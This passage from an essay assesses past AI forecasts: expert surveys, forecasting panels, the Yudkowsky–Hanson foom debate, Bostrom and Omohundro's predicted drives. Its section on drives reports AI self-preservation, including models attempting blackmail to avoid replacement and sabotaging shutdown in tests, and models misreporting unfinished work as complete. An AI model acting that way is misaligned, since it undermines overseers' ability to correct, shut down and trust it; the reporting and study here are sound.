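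A subtler change in wording also has a large effect. AI Impacts asks half the respondents for the years by which the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and asks the other half how likely it is to happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of machines beating people at every task within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports a similar gap, with 29 years for the first group and 46 for the second. Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate answers, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

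The 13-year shift between surveys is therefore smaller than the gap that wording caused within a single survey. But the shift seems real, because the wording stayed the same. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. The surveys are better evidence of how opinion is changing than of the actual date.

To turn the answers into one date, researchers fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three pairs of years and probabilities. They then average everyone's probabilities for each year and find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

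The choice of curve matters most when a respondent's answers stop short of 50%, because the 50% date is then extrapolated. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 4% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 30% within 50. A gamma curve that fits these answers reaches 50% after about 84 years. A lognormal curve, another common choice, fits the last two answers exactly and the first almost as well, but reaches 50% after about 94 years. Both curves also approach 100% over time, so neither can represent the belief that the milestone might never happen.

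Averaging can also mislead by hiding disagreement. The combined 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance of machines beating people at every task by 2027. That could mean everyone gave it 10%, or that one person in ten was certain of it and the rest were certain it wouldn't happen. How a survey combines answers can also change its middle estimate. In 2016, the median respondent who named years gave 100 years for an even chance of automating every occupation, but the survey's headline figure was about 120. The headline figure combined fitted curves and included people who had given probabilities instead of years.

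### Researchers were decades out on mathematics

The clearest test so far is the question of when AI could solve a long-standing unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In 2023 the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to do this by about 2050. The median in the December 2024 survey was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came in September 2026, 21 months after that survey.

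Under the rule Fye and colleagues used for technology forecasts, a 27-year forecast counts as accurate if it is off by no more than about eight years. The 2023 forecast was off by 24 years. The expected date also moved about four years later between the two surveys, even though the event was less than two years away.

A median date allows for earlier arrival, so respondents may have put some probability on the 2020s. But they were also wrong about which tasks AI would be able to do first. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in 17 years, and to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals in 22. AI has since proved such theorems, but it can't yet wire a house.

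Shorter-range forecasts about software did better. Respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, or download and fine-tune a language model unaided. Agents that complete software tasks lasting a day or more can very probably already do both.

### The persuasion tournament and the expert panel

Superforecasters made similar mistakes, so the researchers' lack of forecasting training may not explain theirs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI and other possible threats to humanity. They made forecasts alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their numbers. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils,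 and the specialists gave it 8.6%.

In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' forecast had a Brier score of 0.95 and the specialists' 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. The specialists had given this outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters had, which counts in the specialists' favour, though it is only one event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that both groups also underestimated progress on three other tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

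The institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. Each month it collects forecasts from AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), reports that about half the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

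As a forecast for 2040, that figure scores a respectable 0.16. But 60% over 15 years implies only about 6% a year if the chance was the same every year, and the event happened within about a year of the forecast. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027 and calls this estimate "woefully off".

The panel's forecasts of test scores went out of date even faster. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd forecast that the best AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and most of the panel expected slower progress than he did. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

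The experts were also too cautious about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. In a survey open from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast that AI would solve 14% of its hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%, matching the forecast for 2030.

That leap was less dramatic than it looks. One reader of the institute's report pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so each solution adds almost seven percentage points. The four previous leaders had each solved one problem and together had solved three, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast was still much too low, and Todd gives an even higher score for the end of 2025, 53%.

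In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The longest horizon was then 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. The horizon had more than doubled in less than three weeks, which was most of the increase the median forecasts had allowed for over eight months.

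### Who came closest?

Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, the public and AI company leaders with the progress made over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Most of the forecasters who were too optimistic were company leaders. Developments they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

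Todd was also assessing his own forecasts. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the finding that most people underestimated AI favours his own view. But he reports serious misses of his own, and the main figures are public. He explains two of his mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether AI would keep improving at the faster pace that began in 2024, so he often forecast halfway between that pace and the older, slower one, but the faster pace continued. He also assumed that test scores would rise by a similar number of points each year. When AI can solve only a few per cent of the problems, steady progress tends to multiply the score, so moving from 2% to 4% is as large an advance as moving from 10% to 20%.

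The superforecasters' poor record is harder to explain. They earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, where expecting little change usually works. That habit may have hurt them on AI, though nobody has shown that it did. They have since revised their views more than the experts have. LEAP panellists twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale between mid-2025 and spring 2026. A rating of 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 means a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. By May 2026, superforecasters expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

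Company leaders have a financial reason to sound optimistic, but they also see models before anyone else. Their forecasts have been good a few months ahead. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, a prediction of superintelligence in five years would mean it arrives in five to 15 years. We can't tell from 18 months of results whether the ratio does hold.

### What was too fast, and what held up

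Not every forecast was too slow. At the start of 2025 AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked 421 people to forecast results for the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed their answers:

| Measure | Level when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairs to real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
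| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified. They reasoned that AI companies were training their models for this test and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI agrees with both arguments and finds it slightly puzzling that the scores did not rise further. Forecasters also expected public concern to grow much faster than it did. Some forecasters expected this because they thought AI would disrupt the job market.

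The AI Digest group forecast 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. Most of the LEAP panel, which was chosen for its expertise, did worse, forecasting less than 32% for the end of 2026 even though they made their forecasts more than six months later. The AI Digest forecasters were mainly people early in their careers whom the website had recruited through X and its newsletter. Many would have dismissed them as enthusiasts, and half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030.

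Even this group greatly underestimated revenue, partly because the starting figure included an outdated number for OpenAI, from August 2024. The three companies' combined revenue rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting point. It grew about 4.8-fold. According to Todd, superforecasters made a similar mistake the next year, when they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

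The AI Digest group did no better than chance at forecasting the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise the level for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The group's average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% each time. Their main mistake was underestimating how much a language model could help someone with only basic training to create one of these weapons.

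Forecasts about the whole economy were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and there hasn't been one. These were easier questions, because national employment and output rarely change much in 18 months. Someone who expected little economic effect because they thought AI would improve slowly was right about the economy, but for the wrong reason. Rapid gains in AI's abilities have so far not led to rapid growth, so a forecaster who expects them to do so later needs a separate reason.

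### Does accuracy now mean accuracy about 2050?

Epoch AI's analysis gives little support for adopting the superintelligence dates of the people who did best on the 2025 questions. People who expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030 forecast the 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

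These groups can perform equally well because they may agree about how quickly scores will rise but disagree about what the tests mean. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, who has short timelines, with Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. People with views like Erdil's can expect scores to improve quickly but doubt that high scores mean AI is much closer to doing everything people do. If one person expects human-level AI in 2030 and another in 2060, but both forecast 40% on FrontierMath, a result of 41% doesn't show whose date is more likely to be right.

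The comparison also covered a narrow range of opinion. Of the 421 forecasters, 90% expected machines to beat people at every task by 2040, so most of those with "longer" timelines had dates in the 2030s. The survey therefore provides very little evidence on whether people who expect this in 2035 forecast better than people who expect it in 2090. The five AI tests are also not independent checks, because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others.

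AI's effects outside the tests could distinguish the groups better, but the evidence on them conflicts. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The lack of a large effect on employment fits this view, but revenue grew faster than even the forecasters with short timelines expected.

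### What the panel's 23% meant

*Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. This is one of LEAP's most widely quoted results. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The experts gave a 28% chance to a slow scenario, in which AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. A reader replied that the post had seriously misreported the answers.

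The institute asked panellists to forecast what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the progress made. An answer of 23% for rapid progress is therefore an expected share of votes, which equals the probability of rapid progress only if the panellist expects everyone to agree on what happened.

Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a probability *p*, and expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share *b* to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is then

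*a* × *p* + *b* × (1 − *p*)

If *a* is 60% and *b* is 20%, an answer of 23% means that *p* is only 7.5%. If *b* is zero instead, the same answer means that *p* is 38%. A scenario can also be the best match without coming true. If AI had achieved everything in the rapid scenario except the cancer cures, most people would probably still choose it as the closest of the three.

The panel's forecast for AGI is easy to misread too. In the spring 2026 survey, AGI meant a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question was again about the panel's opinion, this time whether most members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median expert date of 2050, but that date assumes that AGI arrives before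 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely.

Multiplying the two probabilities gives 40% by 2050, not 50%. The experts' other answers put the conditional probability at 75% by 2065, so the overall probability would reach 50% in about 2057. That date is approximate because it combines medians that may come from different people. It is about ten years later than the date AI researchers gave in 2023 for machines that beat people at every task, even though the panel's AGI would not have to do physical work or surpass the best human professionals.

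## Did forecasters foresee the kind of AI that arrived?

Surveys and trend models mostly estimate when machines will be able to do certain things, regardless of how they work. Forecasters who describe the machine itself take a bigger risk, because they may get the decade right but the kind of machine wrong. Anyone who prepared for the machine they described would then be badly prepared for the real one.

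In the 2000s, several of the people who thought most about superintelligence pictured a compact program, written by a small team, that would improve itself by editing its own code. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are very large neural networks, which a few big companies train first on human writing and then by trial and error.

### A program that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help, according to *Seed AI*, an entry on the LessWrong forum. Such an AI might start with very little intelligence and pass the human level after many rounds of rewriting. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated a single seed AI as the default scenario. He expected it to become superintelligent very quickly and then develop nanotechnology, which would give it almost unlimited physical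 power.

Yudkowsky also hoped to build a superhuman AI himself. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical forum post, quotes his team's guess that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The team worked on a new programming language, Flare, for this purpose, and in 2005 Yudkowsky still thought a handful of brilliant people might be enough. The critic admits to picking unflattering examples, and Yudkowsky has since disowned his earliest writing. But the plan reflected a theory of what a mind is. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) divided intelligence into five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

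Today's developers write a fairly short program that sets up a network of many billions of adjustable numbers. The network predicts the next word in a vast amount of text, and the program adjusts the numbers after each error. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. The model's abilities are stored in the numbers that training produces. Developers don't write those abilities themselves or design a mind level by level.

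This changes what self-improvement involves. A model would change little of what it can do by editing its own source code. To produce a better successor, it has to think of experiments, prepare data and run training on thousands of chips for weeks, as human researchers do. The feedback loop that Good described is still possible, and METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic may be an early sign of it. But it needs data centres and electricity, so it would be harder to hide in a basement and probably slower than the loop Yudkowsky had in mind.

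Early thinking about AI goals was less wrong than people often assume. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could learn by asking programmers about hypothetical situations and real decisions, then generalising from their answers, rather than having them write out lists of forbidden acts. Companies now do something similar when they train models on human judgements. But Yudkowsky planned for an AI that understood its own system of goals and could rewrite it. He also considered opaque neural networks that couldn't do this, but treated them as the less demanding case. Developers ended up with opaque networks, and they can't simply look inside one to see what its goals are.

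### The debate of 2008

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on a shared blog about whether one AI might suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". They argued again in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the whole exchange.

Yudkowsky imagined a "brain in a box in a basement", a program built by a small team that added a few deep insights to published research. The program would then improve itself until it far surpassed humanity, within weeks or even hours. His favourite evidence was that chimpanzees do no science, even though a chimpanzee's brain has almost the same areas as a human one and about a quarter of the volume. He concluded that a modest change in design must have made an enormous difference. He looked at what cognitive scientists already understood and guessed that about ten more insights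 of similar size were missing.

Hanson compared a mind to New York City. The city is valuable because of the many things in it, and someone who built a better-planned city in the desert would attract few residents. He argued that a mind is likewise powerful because of all it knows, and that most innovations are small, come from many places and leak to rivals. He thought Yudkowsky's scenario was possible but unlikely.

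Yudkowsky and Hanson also made many smaller predictions in their debate. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective written when GPT-4 was new, searches the 700-page debate for claims that events have since tested. Its author puts Hanson slightly ahead. The table gives the main disagreements. In it, "whole brain emulation" means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What has happened |
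|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising start? | No | Yes | Language models learned far more without it |
| Would AI or whole brain emulation come first? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | AI is far ahead |
| How much hardware does a human-level mind need? | A 2008 desktop might do | A great deal | The best models need data centres |
| Would AI designs converge, so that developers could share improvements? | Not easily | Yes | Nearly all leading models share one basic design |
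| Would AI need the knowledge humans have built up? | Mostly not | Yes | Language models do, but a Go program did not |
| How many insights were missing? | About ten | Thousands, mostly small | Disputed |
| Would one project suddenly outgrow the world? | Probably | Probably not | Not so far |

Yudkowsky was most wrong about hardware. He thought that even a 1996 desktop might be able to run a mind as clever as a person's, and in 2011 he said that throwing computers at the problem was not the answer. Hanson said in the same year that most successes in AI came when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously. His description fits AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, fairly well. Its builders could make it much bigger because they ran it on graphics chips. The computation used in the largest training runs then doubled about every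 six months until 2020.

Yudkowsky's defenders point out that a language model, once trained, can run on a laptop. Critics reply that the laptop versions are much worse than the large ones, and that learning is part of intelligence too. A better defence is that improved algorithms contributed almost as much to progress as additional computation did, according to the figures that showed Cotra's forecast to be too slow. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments on a lot of hardware, which a team in a basement would not have.

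Yudkowsky also doubted that AIs could easily share what they learn. Two AIs might each form their own concept of an apple, and their thoughts would then be in different languages. Hanson replied that new technologies always begin in a confusing variety of styles and then settle on one. AI did settle on the transformer, a network design from 2017, and an improvement to it helps with text, images and speech alike. Some readers of the retrospective still side with Yudkowsky, because companies usually train each new model from scratch and can't transfer one model's knowledge directly into another unless the two share an ancestor. But Hanson was right about the part that matters more for the debate, because a leading project finds it harder to get far ahead when people can copy methods.

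Hanson's worst miss was Cyc, a project whose builders entered millions of facts by hand. He admired it for taking knowledge seriously, and he was right that knowledge would matter but wrong about how a machine would get it. Yudkowsky later claimed a second victory, saying that on Hanson's view something as general as GPT-3 should not exist. He recalled arguing that people design cars without a special part of the brain for it, but the retrospective searched the debate for this argument and did not find it. Yudkowsky did argue that a machine able to do biology research like a person could also learn many other jobs, which fits the breadth of today's models well.

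How much AI depends on human knowledge is harder to settle. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view, but Hanson answered that he had always allowed for narrow tools of that kind. General models start from human text, as Hanson would expect, but developers now also have them practise on problems and learn from their successes.

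The answer to the question about insights depends on what counts as an insight. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways, which fits Hanson's view. One reader of the retrospective replies that the main difference was more computation applied to a very simple design. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the progress "almost entirely empirical" (Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*). If he is right, neither Hanson nor his opponent was quite right, since developers learned what worked without first gaining deep insights into the nature of intelligence.

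The main question is still open because Yudkowsky's claim was about an AI that can carry out its own research, and nobody has built one. So far, no company has left the others behind, and when Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP in November, OpenAI had one too. Yudkowsky does seem to have been wrong about what would come before such an AI. He compared a nearly human mind to a telephone number with one wrong digit, which doesn't get you most of the way to the person you are calling. But AI well short of human level already brings in more than $100 billion a year.

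### Bostrom's picture in 2014

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave ideas of this kind their widest audience. He was more cautious than Yudkowsky about who would succeed, writing that AI might need a very large programme or only a small group, and that nobody could rule out a lone hacker. He also considered several routes to superintelligence besides AI. But he thought progress from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence would probably be explosive, and that a project with a big enough lead might take control of the world.

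Some of the details in Bostrom's account now look dated. He described how hard it would be for a programmer to give a machine the goal of making people happy, because the programmer would have to define happiness in a programming language, and ultimately in mathematical operations and memory addresses. Developers of language models don't do this. The model learns a workable concept of happiness from text, and the developer can refer to it in plain English. Bostrom did discuss machines that learn their values, but he did not expect ordinary conversation to become the usual way to give an AI instructions.

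*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, another forum post, asks whether people at MIRI should now think the problem is easier, given that GPT-4 seems to follow directions and respect moral limits fairly well. Bostrom had already argued that a superintelligence might understand that its programmers meant something else and still pursue the goal they gave it. A model that explains human values well is therefore not a counterexample to his argument, but it does remove one of the difficulties he described. The remaining difficulty is making sure that the model acts on those values when nobody is checking.

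Bostrom's first forecast to be tested, about Go, was too slow. He wrote in *Superintelligence* that if Go programs kept improving at their recent rate, one might beat the world champion in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best players two years after the book came out, and the top-ranked player a year after that.

Reviewers disagree about how far Bostrom's book applies to the AI we have. Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) notes that the design behind ChatGPT appeared three years after Bostrom wrote, but predicts that language models will have a place in any superintelligence. Eden (2026), in *Book Review*, admires the book's warnings and says they concern true artificial intelligence, which he thinks language models are not. If Eden is right, what happens with language models can't be evidence for or against the book.

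### Which abilities came first

Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. He explained this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, with evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so good that people don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because people are not very good at it.

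Knowing the paradox would have helped the RAND panel forecast household robots, and would have helped the AI researchers who expected machines to wire a house before they proved publishable theorems. But part of the order it implies is wrong. Computers became good at recognising objects in photographs in the 2010s, about a decade before they could solve famous problems in mathematics, even though a small child can recognise a cat without effort.

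The supply of examples explains the order better. The internet contained billions of photographs and vast amounts of text, but hardly any records of what fingers feel when they tie a shoelace. Even with examples, machines learn less efficiently than people. Quillette points out that a toddler doesn't need 10,000 labelled pictures to tell a cat from a dog.

AI's abilities also arrived unevenly within purely mental work. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes how Ege Erdil and a colleague, Barnett, disagreed about models that could solve olympiad problems and write complex code but failed at apparently simple planning. Erdil took the failures as evidence of a deep gap in the ability to act independently, and expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to transform economic growth. Barnett expected it to take 10 to 15 years.

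### Tasks that are easy to check

Since then, the clearest divide in AI performance has been between tasks whose results are easy to check and tasks that need judgement. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) tries to measure this divide for software. In March 2026, its author estimated that AI's time horizon was about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on METR's own set of tasks, and considered a factor of more than 100 plausible. The author had previously expected a factor of four.

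METR's best estimate at the time was about 12 hours, so multiplying it by 20 gives 240 hours, or six working weeks. At a 90% success rate, instead of the usual 50%, the horizon was much shorter, probably hours or days.

The gap is so large because a developer can automatically reward the model for correct answers during training, and the model can later write and run its own tests, fix whatever fails and test again. One bad decision then does little harm, because the next round of tests will probably catch it. Redwood Research finds that performance drops sharply from tasks the model can check this way to tasks that a developer can mark but the model can't easily check for itself. The further drop to tasks that are hard for anyone to mark is smaller.

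The author tried the method on two software projects that would each take people three to 30 years of labour. AI completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was poor and the models kept treating unfinished work as complete. On a difficult problem in AI research, they made only about a week's progress. They were bad at finding good ideas and mostly made small adjustments.

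These are one person's tentative estimates, and the post doesn't identify the tasks. But the same divide appears in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a formal proof, and in the poor marks that Epoch AI and METR gave models for less well-defined work. The divide may also be widening. In March the Redwood author thought the time horizon on typical tasks inside AI companies was two or three times shorter than METR's. OpenAI's figures for October suggest it was about ten times shorter, although the two estimates used different methods.

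Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends largely on whether AI research is easy to check. Most of it is not, according to Redwood Research, because the experiments are expensive or someone has to judge which ones are worth running. That would slow an intelligence explosion that relied on AI's present abilities. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson discussed a machine that could do months of work on one kind of task but be unreliable after an hour on another.

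### A critic with good reasons

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus came closer than most AI researchers to explaining what would be difficult. In his 1965 RAND paper *Alchemy and AI*, he predicted that the optimism of the time would fade. He had noticed that early successes in the field repeatedly led to grand claims, followed by unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He said that programs would struggle with ambiguous language, and that people recognise things through unconscious processes and a sense of context rather than explicit rules.

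Armstrong and colleagues made Dreyfus's critique one of their five case studies and found it remarkably accurate for its date. The case also makes it harder to know whom to believe, because Dreyfus was an outsider with no expertise in computing and was extremely rude about the people who had it. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop were by any reasonable standard better qualified to forecast, but they turned out to be wrong and Dreyfus right.

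Dreyfus went too far when he wrote that "the boundary may be near" for digital computers and that progress would need machines of another kind. In the decades that followed, digital computers learned to play chess, translate and answer trivia questions full of wordplay. But the neural networks that eventually mastered language learn from examples and make heavy use of context, so they resemble his account of people more than the programs he criticized.

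In the comments on *AI prediction case study 2*, the forum version of this study, one reader objects that Dreyfus was a professional naysayer, and that we learn nothing by studying someone who always answers "never", because he will be right for a long time about anything difficult. The reply is that Dreyfus's reasons were correct too. That seems the better view, since anyone who took them seriously in 1965 would have known to work on ambiguity and context.

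### Do the predicted drives appear?

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that nearly any goal would give an advanced AI certain tendencies, which he called "drives", however the AI was built. He imagined a very intelligent machine whose only goal was to play good chess. It would have reasons to improve itself, protect its goal from changes, avoid being switched off and acquire more computers, because each of these would help it play better chess.

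Armstrong and colleagues split this into two claims. They regard the weak claim, that an AI could develop the drives without anyone intending it, as almost certainly true because each step follows from the goal. The strong claim, that advanced AI would very probably develop them, needs further assumptions. People are intelligent and have goals, but many turn down powerful jobs and make no effort to become more rational. Anyone who accepts the strong claim must believe either that AI will have different motives from such people, or that such people would also develop the drives if they became superintelligent.

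Omohundro also relied on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about consistent choice. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. A trader can charge them a penny for each swap to a drink they prefer, and repeat the cycle until they run out of money. To be safe from this, an agent has to act as though it gives every outcome a numerical value and maximises the average value it expects. Omohundro concluded that AI would turn itself into such an agent.

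But the theorem doesn't imply that it will. People have inconsistent preferences and lose a little money to extended warranties, but they don't keep making losing trades until they are ruined. An AI might also judge the change too dangerous, since a strict maximiser sacrifices everything that its formula leaves out. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* cites later critics, including the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who argue that such theorems imply little or nothing about how future AI will behave.

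Researchers can now look for the drives in working systems. In 2025 Anthropic gave models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and several rival models did so in about 80%. Nobody had told the models to protect themselves, but the situation was contrived and left them few other ways to avoid replacement.

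Palisade Research, a nonprofit, ran a simpler test the same year. It gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in seven. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared if the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems. This suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task, which is the reason Omohundro gave for such resistance, though he expected it to be much stronger.

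According to Redwood Research's post, models in everyday use skip large parts of a job and then report it as done. The kind of chess machine Omohundro described, by contrast, would never stop looking for a better move. Models trained by having their work graded may have learned to satisfy the grader, which can take much less effort than doing the job well.

The claims about AI's structure that have lasted describe a pressure or difficulty that many different machines would face. Hanson's prediction that designs would converge and Dreyfus's point about ambiguity are examples. Eric Drexler, who forecast AI as a collection of services, says in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years* that his abstract model has held up too, although the technology is unlike anything he anticipated. Some people conclude from cases like these that claims about structure age better than dates. But Cyc,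 the program in the basement and the goal written in code were also claims about structure, and they have done no better than the dates because each described a particular machine.

Structural claims also have an unfair advantage, because few of them give a date by which they could be proved wrong. Yudkowsky's guess of 2008 or 2010 was plainly wrong by 2011. Omohundro never said how often the drives should appear, or in which systems, so his weak claim is consistent with either 7 or 79 sabotaged shutdowns in 100.

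## Can a detailed scenario of the future be right?

A detailed scenario specifies a date, a kind of machine and a chain of events, and any of these can be wrong. If a scenario has ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. If each step has a 90% chance, it is about 35%. Published scenarios of superintelligence contain far more than ten steps, so almost certainly none will come true exactly as written. It is harder to say whether a scenario can be roughly right, and how anyone could tell in advance.

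### Why detail is persuasive

Adding a detail to a story cannot make it more likely, but people often judge the more detailed story more likely. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982 (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second.

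The two groups' answers can't both be right, because every world with an invasion and a suspension is also a world with a suspension. Mentioning a plausible cause more than tripled the estimate. In a similar pair of questions about a 30% fall in American oil consumption, the average estimate was 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% for the fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

Tversky and Kahneman think people make this mistake because they find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely both are together. The first probability is higher, and it raises their estimate of the second. In one test, 58% of students thought a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question gave the age to a second, unrelated man, only 29% made the mistake.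 The connection between age and heart attacks accounted for much of the error, and the events in a good scenario are connected in the same way.

Scenarios can also mislead by leaving out the many ways a plan could fail. A plan's success makes a good story because it follows one series of steps that each look likely. People underestimate the chance of failure because it is spread over dozens of possibilities that each look unlikely.

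Yudkowsky made the same complaint about futurists in his essay *Burdensome Details*, where he interrupts an imagined forecast of an arms race to ask how the forecaster knows it will be China. But he also became the best-known critic of people who dismiss forecasts by multiplying together the probabilities of their details.

### When multiplying misleads

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, applied the arithmetic to whether AI would be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less by 2043. They listed ten necessary steps, gave each a probability between 16% and 95% assuming the earlier steps had succeeded, and multiplied these to get 0.4%. They added that reaching even 10% would require probabilities that feel unreasonably high. The ten probabilities would have to average about 79%.

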